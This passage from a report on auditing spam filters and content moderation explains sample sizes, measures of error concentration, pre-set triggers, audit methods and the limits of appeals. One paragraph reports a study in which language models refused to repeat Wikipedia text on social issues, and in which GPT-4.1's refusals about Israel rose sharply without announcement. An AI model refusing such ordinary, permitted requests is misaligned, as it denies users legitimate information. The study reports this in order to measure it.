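p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the groups have the same rate, the audit still has a 5% chance of reporting a difference. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300.

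| Rates to tell apart | Legitimate items per group |
|---|---|
| 0.6% and 8.6% | about 100 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | about 47,000 |

Auditors can find a large gap between error rates with a small sample. A small gap between very low rates requires a far larger one, and Google has put the average share of legitimate mail that Gmail sends to spam at under 0.05%. Auditors who draw legitimate items at random, as outsiders usually must, need larger samples than a company that can sample its flagged messages separately.

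Random sampling works badly for small groups. If a group produces 1% of the traffic, an auditor has to draw about 230,000 random legitimate items to get 2,300 from that group. About 155,000 would be enough in practice, because the sample would measure everyone else's error rate almost exactly. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing 230,000 takes about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, while reviewing 2,300 from each of two groups takes 38 hours. The auditor therefore has to oversample the small group and then give its items less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

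Oversampling a small group reduces the number of records to label, but finding those records may still require a large search. *ProxyGuard* (2026) notes that finding 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of a population can mean screening about 25,000. If the system already records each message's language or each sender's size, a database query can find the relevant records; otherwise, someone has to look through them.

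The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If a filter flags either all of a sender's messages or none of them, 2,300 messages from 115 senders provide only 115 independent observations. The safest way to compare groups is to sample one message from each of 2,300 senders. If that is impossible, the auditor needs a larger sample, and the more similar the results are within each sender, the larger it has to be.

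Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, illustrate the problem with small samples. They rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. Among the harmless clips, it wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in no identifiable language (16.7%) and 4 of the 46 in English (8.7%). With so few clips, this eight-point gap could easily be chance. The true gap would have had to be about 36 to 41 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

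Subasi and Chudziak had more success with an earlier step in the same system. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text, and Vietnamese splits into more pieces than English. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for English, a statistically significant difference. They could not show that the lost text changed any decision. Still, an auditor can measure this kind of loss on every item without waiting for errors, and a developer can change a length limit in an afternoon.

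Researchers are also looking for ways to audit with fewer queries. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor tests items in random order and stops once the evidence is strong enough, so detecting a large gap takes few queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) starts with a small sample from every group and then chooses further queries in batches instead of at random. Auditors who stop early need a stricter standard of evidence than usual, because running an ordinary 5% test after every batch and stopping at the first positive result will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

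### Measuring concentration

Comparing groups will not reveal errors that are concentrated on a few members of each group. One simple measure of this concentration is the share of all wrongful flags that fall on the worst-hit 1% of senders. Calculating it requires no information about anyone's ethnicity, politics or language.

Suppose 10,000 senders each send 20 legitimate messages, and the filter wrongly flags 2,000 of them (1%). The auditor ranks the senders by how many messages they lost and adds up the losses of the top 100. If those 100 senders lost everything they sent, they account for all 2,000 errors, so the measure is 100%.

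Even when errors fall at random, the worst-hit 1% of senders account for more than 1% of the lost messages. If a filter's 2,000 errors fall at random across 10,000 senders, about 8,180 senders lose nothing, 1,650 lose one message, 160 lose two and ten lose three or more. The worst-hit 100 senders then lose about 210 messages, or 10.5% of the total. A share of 11% would therefore be no cause for concern, while 40% would mean that the filter keeps hitting the same senders.

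Some senders send far more messages than others, which changes the figure expected by chance. The auditor can estimate that figure with a thousand simulations, each of which keeps every sender's number of messages, assigns the same total number of errors at random, and recalculates the measure. If the real result is higher than almost all of the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation. Busy senders will fill the top 1% whether or not the errors are random, so the auditor should also report how many senders lost more than half of their messages.

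The measure fails when errors are very rare. At a rate of 0.05%, the same 10,000 senders lose only about 100 messages, nearly all from different people, so the worst-hit 1% bear almost all the errors by chance. The auditor can instead count the senders who lost two or more messages. Chance would produce fewer than one such sender on average, so finding ten would be strong evidence that the errors are concentrated.

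A random sample of messages will hide repeated errors. If reviewers read one message in 20, a sender who lost all 20 of their messages will probably look like someone who lost one. To measure how concentrated the errors are among senders, the auditor should pick senders at random and review every flagged message from each.

The auditor should then follow the same senders over time. Suppose the average false-positive rate is 1%, and the auditor takes everyone who lost a message in January and measures their rate in February. If the January errors were bad luck, the February rate should be about 1%. If it is 30%, something lasting about these senders sets off the filter. The January data would not distinguish these explanations, because the auditor chose the senders for their errors that month.

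The audit described so far covers one system. To find out whether several filters fail the same person, an auditor needs results from all of them and a measure such as the homogenization ratio.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

Before an audit, a company should commit to a limit on errors and to what it will do if the results exceed that limit. If it sees the results first, it can explain almost anything away. For example, an email provider could promise to retrain its spam filter if any group's false-positive rate is more than one percentage point above everyone else's, and to investigate whenever the filter blocks more than half of a legitimate sender's mail in a month.

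Singh and colleagues build such a limit into their test as a tolerance, the largest gap the auditor will accept. With a tolerance, the audit needs more items. If the true rates are 1% and 2% and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the auditor needs about 9,300 items per group to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance, four times as many as to show that any gap exists.

The burden of proof also matters. Outside auditors normally assume that the gap is acceptable and look for evidence against that. A tiny audit will usually find none, so a company that audits itself could pass by collecting very little data. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might prefer to assume the gap is too large until the data show otherwise, which would give the company a reason to collect enough data.

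When a result is close to the limit, it is sensible to collect more data before announcing a pass or a failure. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether fairness verdicts changed. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose margin of error included the limit changed, while none of the 43 clearer verdicts did. The study reported error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. That minimum is far too low for spam filters, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, most samples of 30 legitimate messages contain no errors.

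Auditors who compare many groups will also find gaps that are due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40% over 20 tests and 92% over 100. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, distinguishing error rates of 1% and 2% then takes about 4,400 items per group instead of 2,300. An option that needs fewer items is to name two or three groups in advance, treat any other gap as a lead, and check it on fresh data.

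A limit can still be too lenient to have any effect. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish their targets in advance, and suggest requiring each company to publish the target it uses internally and give a public reason for any change. They also want companies to commit to a definition of the audited content when they set the target. Otherwise, a platform about to miss its target for Arabic posts could move the hardest posts into a different category.

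### When fairness measures conflict

An auditor might want a filter to have the same false-positive rate, the same precision and the same recall (the share of spam it catches) in every group. Usually this is mathematically impossible, because the three are linked:

false-positive rate = recall × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (spam messages ÷ legitimate messages)

If precision and recall are both 90% for two groups, the false-positive rate is 10% for a group whose messages are half spam and 2.5% for a group whose messages are one-fifth spam. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the groups send the same proportion of spam or the filter never flags a legitimate message.

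Audits are still useful under the formula, but the auditor has to choose which measure to put first. An audit meant to protect honest senders should put the false-positive rate first and report the other two alongside it. The company can still lower the 10% rate by building a better filter, and it can still reduce concentration within a group.

To compare languages, *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026) proposes dividing the lower false-positive rate by the higher one, doing the same for recall, and reporting the smaller of the two ratios. A score of 1 means equal treatment. Mukherjee and Mathew call perfect equality practically impossible and use the score to show whether a platform is moving in the right direction. False-positive rates of 1% and 2% give the same ratio as 0.01% and 0.02%, although the second gap affects far fewer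 people, so a platform should publish the rates as well as the score.

### When group membership is unknown

Email providers and platforms often do not know their users' ethnicity, religion or sexuality, and many users would not want them to. A company could guess from names or writing style, but wrong guesses can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the true false-positive rates of two equally large groups are 1% and 3%, and the guesses are right 80% of the time. The measured rates will be 1.4% and 2.6%. The gap will shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2, and detecting it will take almost three times as many items. Guesses based on writing style can also exaggerate a gap, because the filter may react to the same features.

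Subasi and Chudziak refused to guess at demographic groups because of the risk of bias, so they compared clips by language, which the system already detected. Other audits can often use existing data too. Public registers identify charities, and an email provider knows how much mail each domain sends. Where only the person can supply the information, a company can ask volunteers and have an independent body keep their answers separate from their accounts. The concentration measure doesn't require group information, so privacy is not a good reason to skip the audit altogether.

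### Inside and outside audits

| Method | What it can measure | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside audit of the system's records | Error rates and concentration across all real users | The company controls the definitions, the sample and the reviewers |
| Test accounts | What happens to real messages on a live service | The accounts lack a normal user's history |
| Paired messages | The effect of changing one word, link or sender | No information on how often real messages differ in this way |
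| Requests to a programming interface | A model's verdicts on thousands of chosen texts | No account history, human review or appeals |
| Donated data | Real people's losses, including repeated ones | Volunteers may be unlike other users |

Paired messages give the clearest evidence of cause, as when Targeted Victory swapped the donation link in an otherwise identical email. One pair is not enough, so suppose an auditor sends 1,000. The filter treats both messages alike in 975 pairs, flags only version A in 20, and flags only version B in five. The evidence comes from the 25 pairs with different outcomes. If the change made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would happen about once in 250 audits.

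Programming interfaces let outsiders send texts to a moderation model automatically, so they can repeat an audit cheaply. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked language models from OpenAI and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and also ran the text through OpenAI's moderation service. Overall refusal rates were between 1.2% and 3.9%. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, although OpenAI had announced no such change. A single audit in July would have missed it. Repeated audits can date a change like this, but they can't show why it happened or whether the company intended it.

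Researchers can also test a live service, as *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) did with automated moderation on the streaming site Twitch. A live test covers the complete filter, including parts that a separate interface may leave out, but it still uses the researchers' messages rather than a sample of what people on the site write.

Donated data could fill that gap. Volunteers might share their spam folders or removal notices, which would show whether the same people keep losing posts. But people who have had trouble with a filter are more likely to volunteer, so the error rate among volunteers will probably be higher than among users overall. Spam folders also contain other people's messages, so researchers would need to remove names and content before using them.

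Only the company can measure concentration across everyone, but it has an interest in a good result that outsiders don't share. The strongest design would therefore have the company supply the records and an outsider set the sample size, the groups and the trigger.

Figures for wrongful flags are of little use to spammers, but some other audit results would help them, such as a table showing which language's spam gets through most often. A provider could therefore publish figures for wrongful flags by group and an overall figure for missed spam, and show the detailed missed-spam figures only to regulators or vetted researchers.

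### Why appeals undercount errors

Appeals seem to provide a free audit, since users find the mistakes themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed against 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

But a mistake appears in these figures only if the user notices it, can appeal, takes the trouble to do so and wins. Someone whose email goes to spam usually doesn't notice. Carolina Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* found serious loopholes in the appeals open to people who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex educators and sex workers.

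Agarwal and colleagues show that appeals can establish a minimum number of mistakes, no matter who appeals. Each successful appeal is a mistake the platform has admitted, unless it reversed the decision for another reason. In their example, a platform removes a million items and aims to be wrong about no more than 3% of them, or 30,000. If it later reverses 47,000 of those removals, it has missed its target. Even if a third of the reversals were goodwill gestures or responses to new evidence, the remaining 31,000 or so would still exceed the limit.

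TikTok's figures for late 2025 allow a rough version of this calculation. It removed about 2.9 million videos in Saudi Arabia and restored 146,314 (5.0%). In the United Arab Emirates it removed 787,133 and restored 41,506 (5.3%), according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. If every restored video had been removed in the same quarter, at least about 5% of removals in each country were probably wrong. The true error rates could still differ widely between the countries, for example 6% in one and 20% in the other.

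As with Meta's overturn rates for each language, a low number of reversals doesn't prove that moderation is accurate. If users can appeal against only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed a 3% limit, however bad the moderation is. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" rather than as a pass. They also acknowledge that the check gives less protection to groups that appeal less, and say that nobody should use it as evidence of fairness. Mukherjee and Mathew include the success rate of appeals among their measures for comparing languages, but warn that similar rates can hide a problem if speakers of one language are less aware that they can appeal.

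Independent appeal bodies have similar limits. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in only seven languages, so Greek and Hungarian speakers have to complain in a foreign language. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it decided about 10,300 disputes, but in nearly 7,400 of them the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. Counting those defaults as mistakes would give the platforms an error rate of 88%. The rate was 59% in the cases where the centre could review the content, though disputed decisions are not typical of all the decisions platforms make.

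### A scale of effort for small organisations

A club that rents a spam filter cannot run the kind of audit that a global email provider should. The scale below is inferred from the calculations above and is not an established standard.

| Organisation | Suggested effort |
|---|---|
| Club, school or small forum | Twice a year, read 100 flagged items, or all of them if there are fewer, and list anyone flagged more than once |
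| University, large charity or mid-sized platform | Every quarter, review 300 flagged and 300 passed items, compare two or three groups chosen in advance, and recheck the people wrongly flagged last time |
| Major provider, or a vendor whose filter runs on many sites | Every quarter, review enough items to detect a one-point gap between groups, measure concentration by sender, and let outsiders repeat the tests |

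At 30 seconds an item, the smallest audit takes less than an hour and the middle one about five hours. These audits can find only large problems. If a forum's moderators read 100 flagged posts at random and all of them deserved the flag, up to about 3% of the forum's flags could still be wrong. With 300 posts, the limit falls to about 1%. The list of people flagged more than once may be the most useful part, because a volunteer can read it in minutes and see whom the filter keeps flagging. An organisation should audit more than its size suggests if a flag can have serious consequences, as when a university uses an AI detector's score in a misconduct case.

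Small organisations have too little data to make fine comparisons between groups. A forum that receives five harmless posts a month in a particular dialect would need 38 years to collect 2,300. A vendor whose filter runs on a thousand such forums could collect that many in two weeks, if its customers agreed to share the posts. The vendor should therefore do this part of the audit, and a forum can ask for the results before it signs a contract.
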